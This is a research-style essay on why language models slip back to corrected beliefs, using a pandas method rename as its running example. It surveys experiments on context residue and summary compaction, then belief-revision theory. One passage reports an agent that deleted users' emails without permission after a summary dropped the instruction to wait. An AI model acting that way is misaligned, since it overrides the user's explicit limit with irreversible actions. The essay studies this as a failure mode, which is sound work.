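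Training can change this balance. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuning with informative contexts shifted learning from the feed-forward networks toward attention, and interventions inside the models confirmed that this shift made them rely more on the context.

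## When the old answer stays in the conversation or the correction drops out

People usually correct a model after it has made a mistake. For example, the model writes `applymap`, the program stops with an error, and the programmer explains that the method is now `map`. By then the context contains the old name in the model's own code, in the error message and perhaps in older files. If the model later writes `applymap` again, it may be copying this text rather than returning to what it learned in training, but the output looks the same in both cases.

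### Repeating the case without the old answer

A tester can separate the two explanations by repeating the session without the old answer anywhere in the context. For pandas, this means replacing the earlier replies, error messages and files that contain `applymap` with neutral text of the same length. The correction must also name only the new method, because "use `map`, not `applymap`" puts the old name into the context.

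If the model still writes `applymap`, the name must have come from its weights. If it now writes `map`, the earlier text made the difference, although training may have contributed too. Repeating the test with an invented function, about which the model has no trained belief, shows whether the earlier text is enough by itself.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on real chats. A second model checked 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and flagged 104 (14.3%) for carrying over something unsuitable from an earlier reply. In one example, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. Without the earlier reply in the context, it wrote correct code.

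Huang and colleagues then took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, replaced all the model's earlier replies with filler of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The checker found none of the 96 problems in the new replies, so a long context alone doesn't explain them. Some might have disappeared even if the model had answered again with the original history, so the result probably overstates the effect of removing the earlier replies.

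A model's earlier answer can affect its later ones even when it is a single token. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) gave 22 open models pairs of questions such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" and fixed the first answer as either "Yes" or "No". The first answer changed the log odds of the second, and removing one direction from the models' internal states eliminated at least 83% of this effect in every model. But the first answer didn't always pull the second toward the same word, and in one small model a different system prompt reversed the effect for many pairs.

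*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) also reports that models seldom retract wrong answers unprompted, even when they have the knowledge to recognise the error. A wrong answer therefore usually stays in the context unchallenged until the user notices it.

### The pull of a corrected statement

Residue is the influence of a statement that a later one has explicitly replaced. The clearest evidence of it comes from Ding's October 2026 experiment with corrected facts, such as a meeting that moves from Thursday to Monday.

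Ding built 200 items from ten sentence patterns about facts such as the day of a meeting or the city where someone lives. In the meeting example, the model had to continue "To confirm, the meeting is on" after the correction, and Ding measured the log odds of Thursday, the old day, against Monday, the corrected one. The pull of the old value is the difference between these log odds and those in a control where Thursday is the day of a dinner.

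The pull of 0.6 to 2.3 that Ding found in eight of the nine models is measured in nats, the unit for log odds that use the natural logarithm. Each nat changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. Even a pull of 2.3 nats doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer. If a model would otherwise favour Monday by 4 nats, a pull of that size lowers the probability of Monday from 98% to 85%.

The ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved 2.2 nats away from the old value. Training to follow instructions doesn't explain this difference, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct moved 1.8 nats toward the old value.

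Ding also traced how the old value reached the answer. In six of the nine models, it travels through the positions after the old statement, including the correction itself. While the model processes "Correction: The meeting is on Monday", it can attend to the sentence about Thursday, and the states it computes for the correction can carry some of that information forward. In these models, the pull toward the old value remained intact when Ding blocked attention to the first sentence only at the point where the model was about to name the day. It largely disappeared only when Ding prevented every later position from attending to that sentence.

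In the other three models, including the two largest, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the old statement influenced the answer more directly. Blocking the answer's direct access to that statement cut its influence by at least half.

Marking the old sentence as wrong in advance left most or all of the pull toward the old value. Ding replaced the internal states of the old sentence with those the model computes when the word "Mistake:" comes first. In the eight models with this pull, 72% to 108% of it remained.

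The test texts were short and formulaic, with the correction immediately after the error, and only two of the nine models had instruction training. The experiment shows that an error can still influence a model just after it is corrected, but not how that influence changes over a long session.

### Competition from many earlier values

An old project may contain dozens of outdated statements, so it matters whether their effects accumulate. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock", with 3 to 400 values in succession for each of 46 categories. The models then had to report the latest value in every category.

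Each time the number of values doubled, accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points. Most errors were earlier values from the right category. With few updates, the wrong answer tended to be a value from just before the latest one. As the number of updates grew, models gave values from much further back, and eventually some that had never appeared.

In another test, Wang and Sun kept the length of the stream constant and varied how many categories the models had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories but was right less than 5% of the time with 46, so length can't be the whole explanation. But having more categories also meant the model had to track and write more at once, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the old values.

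Telling models to forget all earlier values in a category improved accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates. Wrong answers then clustered around the values that appeared just before the instruction. Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, so these results don't cover current models.

Chattaraj and Raj ran a larger comparison in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (March 2026). They gave 39 models similar streams and asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest.

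All 39 models did better overall on the first value, which is surprising because the latest value is closer to the question. The size of the difference varied enormously, as these overall scores show (the maximum is about 188):

| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

A model can get a low score for the latest value by returning to old values or by giving none. Of the errors on this question, 56% were earlier values from the right category, and in another 42.5% the model gave no value. Model size explained only about 6% of the variation in these scores, so a larger model isn't necessarily better at keeping track of updates.

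The programmer's case is easier in one respect because the method name changed only once. The forty calls to `applymap` also all repeat the same competing answer, whereas these streams contain many different ones. Hu and colleagues' results on repeated assertions suggest that additional copies eventually have little further effect.

### Work built on a withdrawn assumption

A mistaken assumption can shape an entire document or program, so correcting it can take more than a local change like replacing one method name. *Clarification Is Not Correction*, a September 2026 paper from Meta, gives the example of a user who asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. After the user explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failure, the assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the reassuring tone it chose for the board.

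The paper tests whether the order of information matters. When the clarification came first, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 50.0% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 55.4%. When the ambiguous request came first, these figures fell to 42.8% and 45.7%, although the models had equivalent information by the end.

A judge model also scored how much of the withdrawn interpretation remained in the final work. The average score was 0.125 for writing, 0.141 for planning and 0.256 for coding. According to the paper, coding scored highest because an early assumption in code can determine the interfaces, data formats and order of operations, so changing a few lines doesn't remove it. Coding tasks also had the lowest success rate, 24.4%, and their difficulty may account for some of the difference.

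Replacing the conversation with a summary raised the success rate from 43.2% to 48.7%, but it also raised the score for leftover assumptions from 0.177 to 0.228. In a separate check, 62.5% of summaries made an unresolved question look settled. A summary can therefore help a model finish the task while making an early guess harder to correct.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the two models under test. The paper doesn't rule out other effects of order, such as a preference for recent text. The amount of leftover material also did not consistently increase when the ambiguous request came first. The comparison between coding and writing is suggestive, but it needs more models and human judges.

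*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the general problem as an inequality. When a user explains a task bit by bit, it says, the model's own earlier replies lower its chance of success on average:

P(correct | user's messages and model's replies) < P(correct | user's messages alone)

Huang and colleagues found that removing a model's earlier replies recovered some of the accuracy lost on math problems presented in pieces. In ordinary chats, removing them slightly reduced the quality of the answers, partly because users sometimes refer to what the model wrote before.

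### Corrections after repeated use of an error

The programmer might notice `applymap` only after the model has used it in several files. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) studied this situation with arithmetic. In a typical problem, someone buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2. A false note gives the total cost of the pens as $27, so the model answers $55 instead of $46. Further messages then lead it to reuse the wrong figure for up to eight turns.

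Kwon tried two kinds of correction. A generic one said only that something above was wrong and asked the model to recheck. A directed one identified the error, for example the subtotal for the pens, but did not give the right figure. The table shows the share of cases in which Llama-3.1-8B then reached the right answer:

| Turns of use | Generic correction | Directed correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
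| 2 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The directed correction worked better at every point and lasted longer. The success rate for generic corrections fell sharply, from 0.42 to 0.04, but each figure comes from eight problems with three runs each, so the drop is from ten successes to one out of 24 runs. The rate also rose to 0.58 after four turns, which makes it hard to infer a steady decline.

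Kwon next put unrelated filler between the repeated error and the correction. Success rose from 0.17 without filler to 0.50 with the most filler for the generic correction, and from 0.62 to 0.79 for the directed correction. These results are evidence against simple forgetting, which should make recovery harder as the original prices move further back. Kwon concludes that the model was anchored to its recent wrong answers and that distance weakened this effect.

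This result is compatible with dilution. The filler came after the wrong figures but before the correction, so the model could have attended less to the wrong figures while the correction was still recent. In the programmer's session, the added text comes after both the old code and the correction. To find out whether a correction lasts, a test must therefore put the filler after it.

### What a summary leaves out

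Compaction can remove a correction, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever a summary discards is unavailable for the rest of the session. Long sessions can be compacted many times. If each summary independently had a 90% chance of keeping a correction, the correction would have a 59% chance of surviving five summaries.

Even if the user repeats the correction, the model may lack the information it needs to act on it. In a second set of experiments, Kwon started a new session in which the model had only a short note about the shopping problem. Some notes kept the prices and quantities, while others kept only the wrong total. With the shortest notes and a directed correction, Llama-3.1-8B recovered the right total in 99% of cases and Grok 4.3 in 100% when the note had the prices and quantities, but neither ever did when it had only the wrong total. Padding the notes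 that had only the wrong total to the length of the others made no difference.

Kwon acknowledges that the failure is unsurprising, because no model can recalculate a sum without the numbers. When the note was blank, Grok 4.3 and Llama always declined to answer. When it contained the wrong total, Grok 4.3 repeated that total in 57% of cases, and Llama gave a wrong number in 17%. The tested OpenAI and Anthropic models declined in both situations.

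But when those models had to put a number in a required field, as is common in software, GPT-5.4 gave the wrong total from the note in 72% of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 85% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all of them. When the note was blank, their guesses never matched that total. A summary that keeps a wrong conclusion without its source can therefore be worse than no summary, especially if the model has no way to decline to answer.

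An error can also spread from one summary to the next. Kwon had models keep a running total over eight purchases and compress their notes after each one. When Kwon planted one wrong subtotal at the start, an average of about seven of the eight totals were wrong for both Llama and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with none without the planted error.

Kwon's directed correction identified the error without giving the right answer. When the user supplied the right total, Llama and Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted it every time, even without the prices. Claude Opus 4.8 adopted it in only 22% of cases and otherwise declined. For pandas, "the method is now `map`" should therefore work better than "that method name is wrong" when the supporting documentation is lost. A trained belief adds another risk, because a model without the documentation can still give the answer it learned in training, `applymap`.

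The most direct evidence that summaries lose what users say involves instructions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but told it, "don't act until I tell you to." In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the software summarised the context, which happened once it exceeded 100,000 tokens. After the summary, a message such as "continue" restarted the work, and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions.

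Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost it, and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it. Losing the instruction was evidently the main cause of the deletions, though the agent deleted no emails in most of the sessions without it.

In a wider test, the summarising methods kept an average of 17% of such instructions. Wang and colleagues usually placed the instruction in the first message of a session of about 100,000 tokens. They tested GPT-5.4-mini on longer sessions, where it kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the type of session. When there were only 10,000 tokens to summarise, some methods kept about 90% in sessions where an agent used tools. Summarising prompts focus on the goal, the current state of the work and the next steps, and a summary can cover all of these while leaving out an instruction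 about how to do the work. It can probably leave out a remark about a method name in the same way.

Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of email sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary dropped the instruction and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. A summary of the pandas session could likewise omit the correction and list "finish the `applymap` conversion" as the next step. Any check of the text the model receives should therefore cover the old name as well as the new one.

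## What belief-revision theory requires of a lasting correction

A model is sometimes right to return to `applymap`. A careful programmer would do the same if a later message showed that the project runs on an old version of pandas. Belief-revision theory, which grew out of computer science and philosophy, studies how an ideal reasoner should change its beliefs after learning something that contradicts them. The theory helps distinguish text that should be allowed to overturn a correction from text that shouldn't.

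### The AGM postulates

The dominant version of the theory is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The model represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes every sentence that follows logically from those in it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006). If K contains "the method is `map`" and "if the method is `map`, the old test file will break", it also contains "the old test file will break".

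Let c be the programmer's correction, "the method is `map`", and let ¬c be its negation, which the model believes from training. Expansion, K + c, adds c and its consequences to K and removes nothing. Revision, K ∗ c, also removes old beliefs where they would contradict the new one. AGM revision has six basic postulates, and these three matter most for corrections:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
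|---|---|---|
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent believes what it has just learned. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the new sentence contradicts nothing the agent believes, the agent adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | The agent does not end up believing a contradiction. |

Success and Consistency together mean that an agent who has just received the correction believes c and no longer believes ¬c. Success is the most controversial of the basic postulates, because an agent should reject some new claims.

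The theory also distinguishes revision, where the agent learns that it was wrong, from updating, where the world has changed. The pandas case is partly an update, since `applymap` was the right name until version 2.1.0. A good correction changes the model's belief about current pandas but not its belief about older versions, since the programmer may still need the old name for old code. One approach attaches a time to every sentence, so that the old name for older versions doesn't contradict the new name for current ones.

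### Why irrelevant text should leave a correction alone

Suppose the agent accepts the correction and then reads n further sentences, x₁ to xₙ. Each sentence is consistent with what the agent believes when it arrives. Write K₀ for the beliefs just after the correction and Kᵢ for the beliefs after sentence xᵢ. Then the correction survives:

1. By Success, K₀ contains c.
2. Suppose the beliefs before some sentence xᵢ contain c. Since xᵢ contradicts none of them, Vacuity gives Kᵢ = Kᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ.
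3. Expansion removes nothing, so Kᵢ also contains c.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 for every sentence shows that Kₙ contains c.

The agent doesn't come to believe ¬c alongside c either, because Consistency applies at every step.

The proof works for any n, so a million sentences about plant cells should have no more effect on the correction than one. The AGM model also does not explicitly represent time. In it, beliefs change only in response to new sentences and do not fade. A language model that follows a correction and then returns to its trained answer after neutral filler, as some small models do, therefore violates one of the theory's basic postulates.

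Vacuity doesn't protect a correction once a later message contradicts something the agent believes. In *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, Jin and Thielscher (2006) discuss an extreme rule called amnesic revision, under which an agent that receives a sentence contradicting its beliefs keeps only that sentence and its consequences. The rule satisfies every AGM postulate, yet under it a single unexpected test failure would erase the programmer's correction along with everything else the agent believed. Long coding sessions contain many such surprises, so a theory of lasting corrections also has to cover them.

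### Beliefs need an ordering behind them

A set of beliefs doesn't determine what an agent should give up after a surprise. *Belief Revision I* (Huber, 2014) gives the example of Sophia, who believes that it will rain on Tuesday, that Wednesday will be sunny, and that weather forecasts are always reliable. When she learns that the forecast predicts rain on both days, she gives up her belief about Wednesday, because she holds it less firmly than her belief in forecasts. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. She now has to give up either her belief that she heard the forecast correctly or her belief that forecasts are always reliable. AGM theory doesn't determine which, because it uses an ordering of her beliefs for the first revision but doesn't supply a new one for the second.

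Later theories therefore revise a belief state, which includes both the beliefs and the ordering. One way to represent a belief state is to rank all possible worlds, meaning complete descriptions of how things might be, by how plausible the agent finds them. The agent believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible worlds. After learning a sentence, it considers only the worlds where that sentence is true, and believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible of those.

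In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates for repeated revision. Here the correction c comes first, a later message s comes second, and K stands for the whole belief state:

| Postulate | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | s implies c | Learning c and then s leads to the same beliefs as learning s alone. |
| C2 | s implies ¬c | Learning c and then s leads to the same beliefs as learning s alone. |
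| C3 | K ∗ s contains c | (K ∗ c) ∗ s contains c. |
| C4 | K ∗ s does not contain ¬c | (K ∗ c) ∗ s does not contain ¬c. |

Learning c must not change the plausibility order among the possible worlds where c is true, or among those where c is false. It can only move the first group relative to the second, and it must not make any world in the first group less plausible relative to one in the second.

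C2 is the postulate closest to the problem of residue. If someone says that a meeting is on Thursday and then corrects it to Monday, C2 requires the agent to believe what it would have believed if nobody had mentioned Thursday. C2 is also the most disputed of the four. Jin and Thielscher discuss an example by Konieczny and Pérez in which an agent learns that both the adder and the multiplier in a circuit work, and then that the adder doesn't. Because the second message contradicts the first as a whole, C2 makes the agent forget that the multiplier works. Jin and Thielscher still defend C2, arguing that learning a fact gives no reason to reorder the worlds where that fact is false.

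The four postulates allow many ways of changing the ordering. Craig Boutilier's natural revision changes it as little as possible, moving only the most plausible c-worlds to the top. Abhaya Nayak's lexicographic revision changes it as much as the postulates allow, putting every c-world ahead of every world where c is false.

Darwiche and Pearl objected to natural revision with an example in which an agent sees what seems to be a bird, and then sees that it is red. An expert later establishes that the animal isn't a bird. Natural revision satisfies C1 to C4, but it makes the agent stop believing that the animal is red, even though its colour has nothing to do with whether it is a bird.

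Jin and Thielscher's solution is a further postulate, Independence:

If K ∗ s does not contain ¬c, then (K ∗ c) ∗ s contains c.

Under this postulate, the agent keeps believing c after a later message if that message alone would not have led it to reject c. Learning that the animal isn't a bird would not by itself have made the agent think it wasn't red, so the agent must go on believing that it is red. Booth and Meyer (2011) independently arrived at the same postulate in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*. They also proposed restrained revision, which satisfies the postulate while changing the ordering as little as possible. Restrained revision works like natural revision, except that it also breaks ties between equally plausible worlds in favour of c.

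### One correction and one unrelated surprise

Suppose the model also believes r, that the company's server runs Linux. The four possibilities have the following ranks, where 0 is the most plausible and larger numbers are less plausible:

| | Linux (r) | Windows (¬r) |
|---|---|---|
| `applymap` (¬c) | 0 | 1 |
| `map` (c) | 1 | 2 |

At first the agent believes that the method is called `applymap` and that the operating system is Linux. A possibility has rank 1 if one of these beliefs is false in it and rank 2 if both are, so the operating system is no evidence about the method's name.

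The programmer then gives the correction. Under every rule, `map` with Linux becomes the most plausible possibility, so all the agents write `map` and nobody could tell them apart by asking what they believe. Next, a log file shows that the server actually runs Windows. Each agent now adopts the most plausible possibility that includes Windows:

| Rule | Order after the correction, most plausible first | Method after the surprise |
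|---|---|---|
| Natural revision | `map` + Linux, `applymap` + Linux, `applymap` + Windows, `map` + Windows | `applymap` |
| Restrained revision | The same | `applymap` |
| Lexicographic revision | `map` + Linux, `map` + Windows, `applymap` + Linux, `applymap` + Windows | `map` |
| Ranking conditionalization | `map` + Linux (0), `map` + Windows (1), `applymap` + Linux (3), `applymap` + Windows (4) | `map` |

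Natural revision promotes only `map` with Linux and leaves `map` with Windows in last place. When Linux turns out to be wrong, the agent falls back on `applymap`. Restrained revision could help only by breaking a tie. The only tie in the original ranks was between `map` with Linux and `applymap` with Windows, and it disappears when `map` with Linux moves to the top. (Ranking conditionalization, which also needs a number for the strength of the correction, comes from a theory described below.)

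None of the postulates for repeated revision prevents this reversion. C1 and C2 don't apply, because running Windows implies nothing about the method. C3, C4 and Independence depend on what the agent would have believed if it had learned about Windows without the correction. It would have kept believing in `applymap`, which has rank 1 with Windows while `map` has rank 2. So K ∗ s contains ¬c, and these three postulates don't apply either.

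This gap affects corrections in general. The agent in the animal example had no opinion about the animal's colour before seeing it, but a correction contradicts a belief the agent already had. Without the correction, an unrelated message would leave that earlier belief in place, so Independence never protects the correction of a trained belief against an unrelated surprise.

Restrained revision goes further and requires the reversion. Booth and Meyer say that two sentences counteract if learning either one alone would leave the agent disbelieving the other. `map` and Windows counteract because the agent expected neither and considers the two together less plausible than either alone. This is true even though neither is evidence against the other. When two messages counteract, restrained revision gives the agent the beliefs it would have had after the second message alone, so the programmer's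 earlier correction has no effect. Darwiche and Pearl had considered and rejected a rule with this result.

Booth and Meyer defend restrained revision by arguing that newer information isn't always better, which is a problem for lexicographic revision. Suppose someone comments after the correction, "If the method is `map`, tonight's build will pass," and then the build fails. The correction, the comment and the failure can't all be right. Lexicographic revision drops the correction and keeps the comment because the comment came later, while restrained revision keeps the correction. Booth and Meyer prove that restrained revision preserves all current beliefs through any series of messages that are each consistent with those beliefs, even if the messages contradict one another.

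Changing the ordering too little can also stop an agent from reaching the truth, however many times it revises its beliefs. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) summarises research on this problem. Under suitable assumptions, conditioning and lexicographic revision can eventually reach the truth in every problem that some method can solve, but minimal revision, which works like natural revision, can't always do so.

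### Firmness as a number

In the build example, the result should depend on how reliable the comment and the correction are. An ordering of worlds alone can't represent this information. Spohn, in *Ranks AGM Style*, argues that belief-revision theory doesn't deserve its name until it solves the problem of repeated revision. His solution, ranking theory, gives each world a whole number, as in the table above, and calculates with these numbers.

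*Ranking Theory* (Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn) defines the rank of a sentence p, κ(p), as the lowest rank of any world where p is true. At least one world must have rank 0. An agent believes c if κ(¬c) is above 0, and κ(¬c) is the firmness of that belief. Before the correction, κ(c) was 1, so the agent believed ¬c (`applymap`) with firmness 1.

To accept c with firmness n, the agent shifts the two groups of worlds:

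- If c is true in world w, its new rank is κ(w) − κ(c).
- If c is false in world w, its new rank is κ(w) − κ(¬c) + n.

This is ranking conditionalization, or Spohn conditionalization. With n = 3, it gives the ranks 0, 1, 3 and 4 in the worked example. A firmness of 1 or more would have been enough for `map` to survive the news about Windows.

The news about Windows also leaves the firmness of the correction unchanged. Suppose the agent accepts Windows with firmness 2. The new ranks are 0 for `map` with Windows, 3 for `applymap` with Windows, 2 for `map` with Linux and 5 for `applymap` with Linux. The lowest rank for `applymap` is still 3. In general, if the agent accepts an unrelated surprise s with firmness m, then:

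new κ(¬c) = min(κ(¬c | s), κ(¬c | ¬s) + m) = old κ(¬c)

Here κ(¬c | s) is the conditional rank, κ(¬c and s) − κ(s). The last step holds because the two conditional ranks are equal when s is irrelevant to c. Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision II*, adds that accepting s leaves s and c independent if they were independent before the shift.

Relevant evidence does change the firmness. In the build example, suppose the agent accepted the correction with firmness 3 and had no opinion about the build. If it then accepts the comment with firmness 1, `map` with a failed build gets rank 1, while `applymap` with a failed build has rank 3. When the build fails, the agent still believes in `map`, but with firmness 2. If it had accepted the comment with firmness 5, it would have returned to `applymap`.

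Huber interprets these numbers as counts of sources. If an agent believes in `map` with firmness 3, three independent, minimally reliable sources in favour of `applymap` would make it suspend judgment, and a fourth would bring the old belief back. Yes-or-no beliefs can't represent the effect of the first two sources, which weaken the belief without overturning it. Huber makes a similar criticism of Jin and Thielscher, who count a belief as independent of another if it survives when the other turns out to be false. By that definition, a fan's belief that the team will win is independent of the captain's fitness if the fan still expects a win after hearing that the captain is unfit, even though the news makes a win less likely.

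The difference κ(¬c) − κ(c) resembles log odds, and the correction raised the agent's value from −1 to +3. But ranks aren't probabilities, and Kern-Isberner and colleagues develop ranking theory as an independent theory of belief.

The theory also sets an exact standard for the residue a corrected belief may leave. Suppose every day is equally plausible for a meeting, and the agent first accepts Thursday, then accepts a correction to Monday with firmness 3. Monday ends at rank 0 and Thursday at rank 3, the same ranks they would have if nobody had mentioned Thursday. Thursday remains more plausible than Wednesday, which is reasonable, but it has no extra pull against Monday. The pull that Ding measured in most models departs from this standard.

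Versions of ranking theory differ on how to treat repeated corrections. Spohn conditionalization sets the firmness of a belief to a given number each time, while Jin and Thielscher's reinforcement revision adds to it. They justify the addition by citing the case of several independent sources. A programmer who pastes the same sentence into the session again isn't a new source, so a rational agent wouldn't become more confident. Repetition can still help a language model that attends less and less to the first copy.

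### Five requirements

From this theory we can derive five requirements for a lasting correction:

| Requirement | Basis in the theory | What the pandas model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Success and Consistency | Write `map` when the correction comes directly before the request. |
| Survival of irrelevant text | Vacuity | Write `map` after any amount of text that contradicts nothing it believes. |
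| Survival of unrelated surprises | Ranking conditionalization; also lexicographic revision in the worked example | Write `map` after learning that the server runs Windows. |
| Firmness that only relevant evidence reduces | Ranking conditionalization | Keep the same log odds for `map` unless the added text bears on the method's name. |
| Spread to consequences | Logical closure | Recognise that an old test file that calls `applymap` will break. |

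The basic postulates imply that a correction must be accepted and must survive irrelevant text, so these requirements are hard to reject without rejecting the theory. Whether it must also survive unrelated surprises is more controversial, as restrained revision shows. But someone who corrects a model almost certainly wants the correction to outlast news about the server, so I count surviving such surprises as a requirement for corrections, even if it isn't a law of rational belief.

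The firmness requirement is the most demanding of the first four, because a model can violate it while still getting nearly every answer right. If irrelevant text lowers the log odds of `map` at all, it has weakened the correction, and enough of that text could make the model return to `applymap`.

It is harder to specify which other beliefs a correction should change, because that depends on why the agent held them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two people who have the same beliefs but would revise them differently. In the pandas case, suppose two agents both believe that the team's style guide recommends `applymap`. One has read the guide, and the other assumes that it recommends whatever method is current. After the correction, the first should still believe that the guide recommends `applymap`, while the second should now believe that it recommends `map`. A fair test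 therefore uses consequences that follow from the correction together with facts stated in the context, such as the contents of the test file.

Deciding which text is irrelevant also takes some care. One proposal, which goes back to Rohit Parikh, divides an agent's beliefs into parts that share no vocabulary and allows a new message to affect only the parts it concerns. This works for the server, but it fails if the agent believes that the installed version is pandas 2.2 and that the method is `map`. Those two beliefs can share no vocabulary in the formal language, even though evidence of an older version is a good reason to doubt `map`. Ranking theory handles this case because it defines relevance by how much one sentence changes the firmness of another.

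No revision rule can satisfy the principles of both approaches in every case. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2019) proves that Parikh's principle is inconsistent with C1 to C4, and that it also conflicts with Independence and Spohn's conditionalization. When testing a correction, it is therefore safer to choose surprises that are irrelevant to it under both approaches.

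Four faults can bring `applymap` back. A trained belief that overpowers the correction breaks the acceptance requirement. A correction that loses influence first breaks the firmness requirement and then, if the loss continues, the requirement that it survive irrelevant text. Old code is harder to judge, because new examples of working code with `applymap` are relevant evidence and may reasonably make the correction less firm, but code that the programmer has already declared outdated should not. If compaction has removed the correction, the model breaks none of the requirements.

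### A belief state made of weights and text

In AGM revision, the agent first gives up ¬c and then adds c. A correction in the context can't remove ¬c from the weights, which still favour `applymap`. This might suggest that the theory doesn't apply to a model with fixed weights, or that such a model can never satisfy it.

Belief-revision theory doesn't specify where an agent stores its beliefs. A belief state has to determine what the agent answers now and what it would answer after reading any further text. A language model's weights and context together do this. Reading a message changes the state by adding the message to the context, while the weights stay the same.

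Jin and Thielscher describe two theories, by Daniel Lehmann and by Konieczny and Pérez, in which an agent's belief state is the sequence of everything it has learned. The agent revises its beliefs by adding a sentence to the end of the sequence. The only difficult part is the rule that turns the sequence into beliefs, which uses a fixed ordering from outside the sequence, much as a language model uses its weights.

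The basic version of Konieczny and Pérez's theory is equivalent to lexicographic revision. An agent with a fixed starting point and an unchanging rule can therefore keep a correction through both irrelevant text and the surprise in the worked example. So fixed weights don't make reversion inevitable, because it depends on how the model combines them with the text.

Jin and Thielscher consider the fixed ordering a weakness of these theories, partly because the agent can never change how it revises its beliefs and partly because it is unclear where the ordering comes from. In a language model, the ordering comes from training. Aravanis models the training of simple neural networks with yes-or-no inputs and outputs as a series of belief revisions, but that work covers only changes to the weights, not corrections in the context.

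Lehmann's theory also suggests a strict test for filler. One of its postulates requires that adding a sentence the agent already believes makes no difference, either immediately or after any later messages. By this standard, an essay containing only facts the model already believes should not change the log odds of `map` at all.

The third requirement needs a different test, because ordinary filler tests vary the amount of text and can't show whether a correction survives unexpected information. A tester could use two contexts of the same length that differ only in one sentence, which says that the server runs Linux, as the model expected, or Windows. If the model goes back to `applymap` more often in the Windows context, it resembles an agent that uses natural revision. It has accepted `map` for the situation it expected, but hasn't given the correction enough weight to carry over to others.

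### Models that fall short of ideal belief

AGM belief sets contain all their logical consequences, but language models miss consequences of what they have accepted and sometimes contradict themselves. It may therefore seem that no postulate about these sets could apply to a model.

People don't meet this standard either. Isaac Levi's answer, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that a belief set contains what someone is committed to believing, including consequences they have never thought of. Kern-Isberner and colleagues similarly defend closure only for belief as a disposition, because nobody could consciously think every consequence of their beliefs. Exact AGM revision is also computationally intractable in the worst case, so practical systems often have to approximate it (Almeida and Casals, 2026, *From Doyle to AGM*). Missing some consequences therefore doesn't show that a system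 has no beliefs or that the theory is the wrong standard for it.

The proof that corrections survive irrelevant text barely depends on logical closure. Some versions of the theory use a belief base, a list of sentences that needn't include their consequences. Adding a compatible sentence to the list doesn't remove the others, so the correction still survives. A logically closed set that contains a contradiction contains every sentence, but a belief base that contains one doesn't have to. This makes a belief base a better model of a context that includes both the old code and the correction.

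Closure matters most for the fifth requirement, and the objection is serious there. Kern-Isberner and colleagues point out that closure fails if an agent believes whatever it considers sufficiently probable. A model that follows each of 100 independent corrections with a probability of 99% would follow all of them only 37% of the time. For a system that works with probabilities, testing particular, important consequences is more realistic than requiring every one.

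A more serious problem arises when a model has no stable answer before the correction. If it writes `applymap` or `map` depending on how the programmer words the request, it has no settled belief for the correction to replace, and a later `applymap` may be only weak evidence that it has returned to one. The theory is therefore most useful for questions the model answers consistently across wordings, both before the correction and immediately after it. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that such consistency is common in strong models, though far from complete.

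The requirements are also useful to someone who rejects the idea that language models have beliefs. The programmer needs the model to still write code that calls `map` after two hundred pages of irrelevant text, whether or not it believes anything about pandas.

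## When returning to the trained belief is right

Suppose the programmer had misremembered the change and told the model that `applymap` is now called `mapcells`. A model that kept following this correction would write code that fails at every call to `mapcells`. It would do better to keep its trained belief, at least until it had checked the new name.

### Ways to refuse a correction

The Success postulate requires an agent to believe whatever it has just learned, so it rules out keeping a trained belief over a correction. One objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an agent may find some statements so implausible that nothing could make her believe them. Garapa (2022) considers Success reasonable when a law changes, because new decisions should follow the latest version, but unrealistic when the new information lacks credibility or contradicts very firm beliefs.

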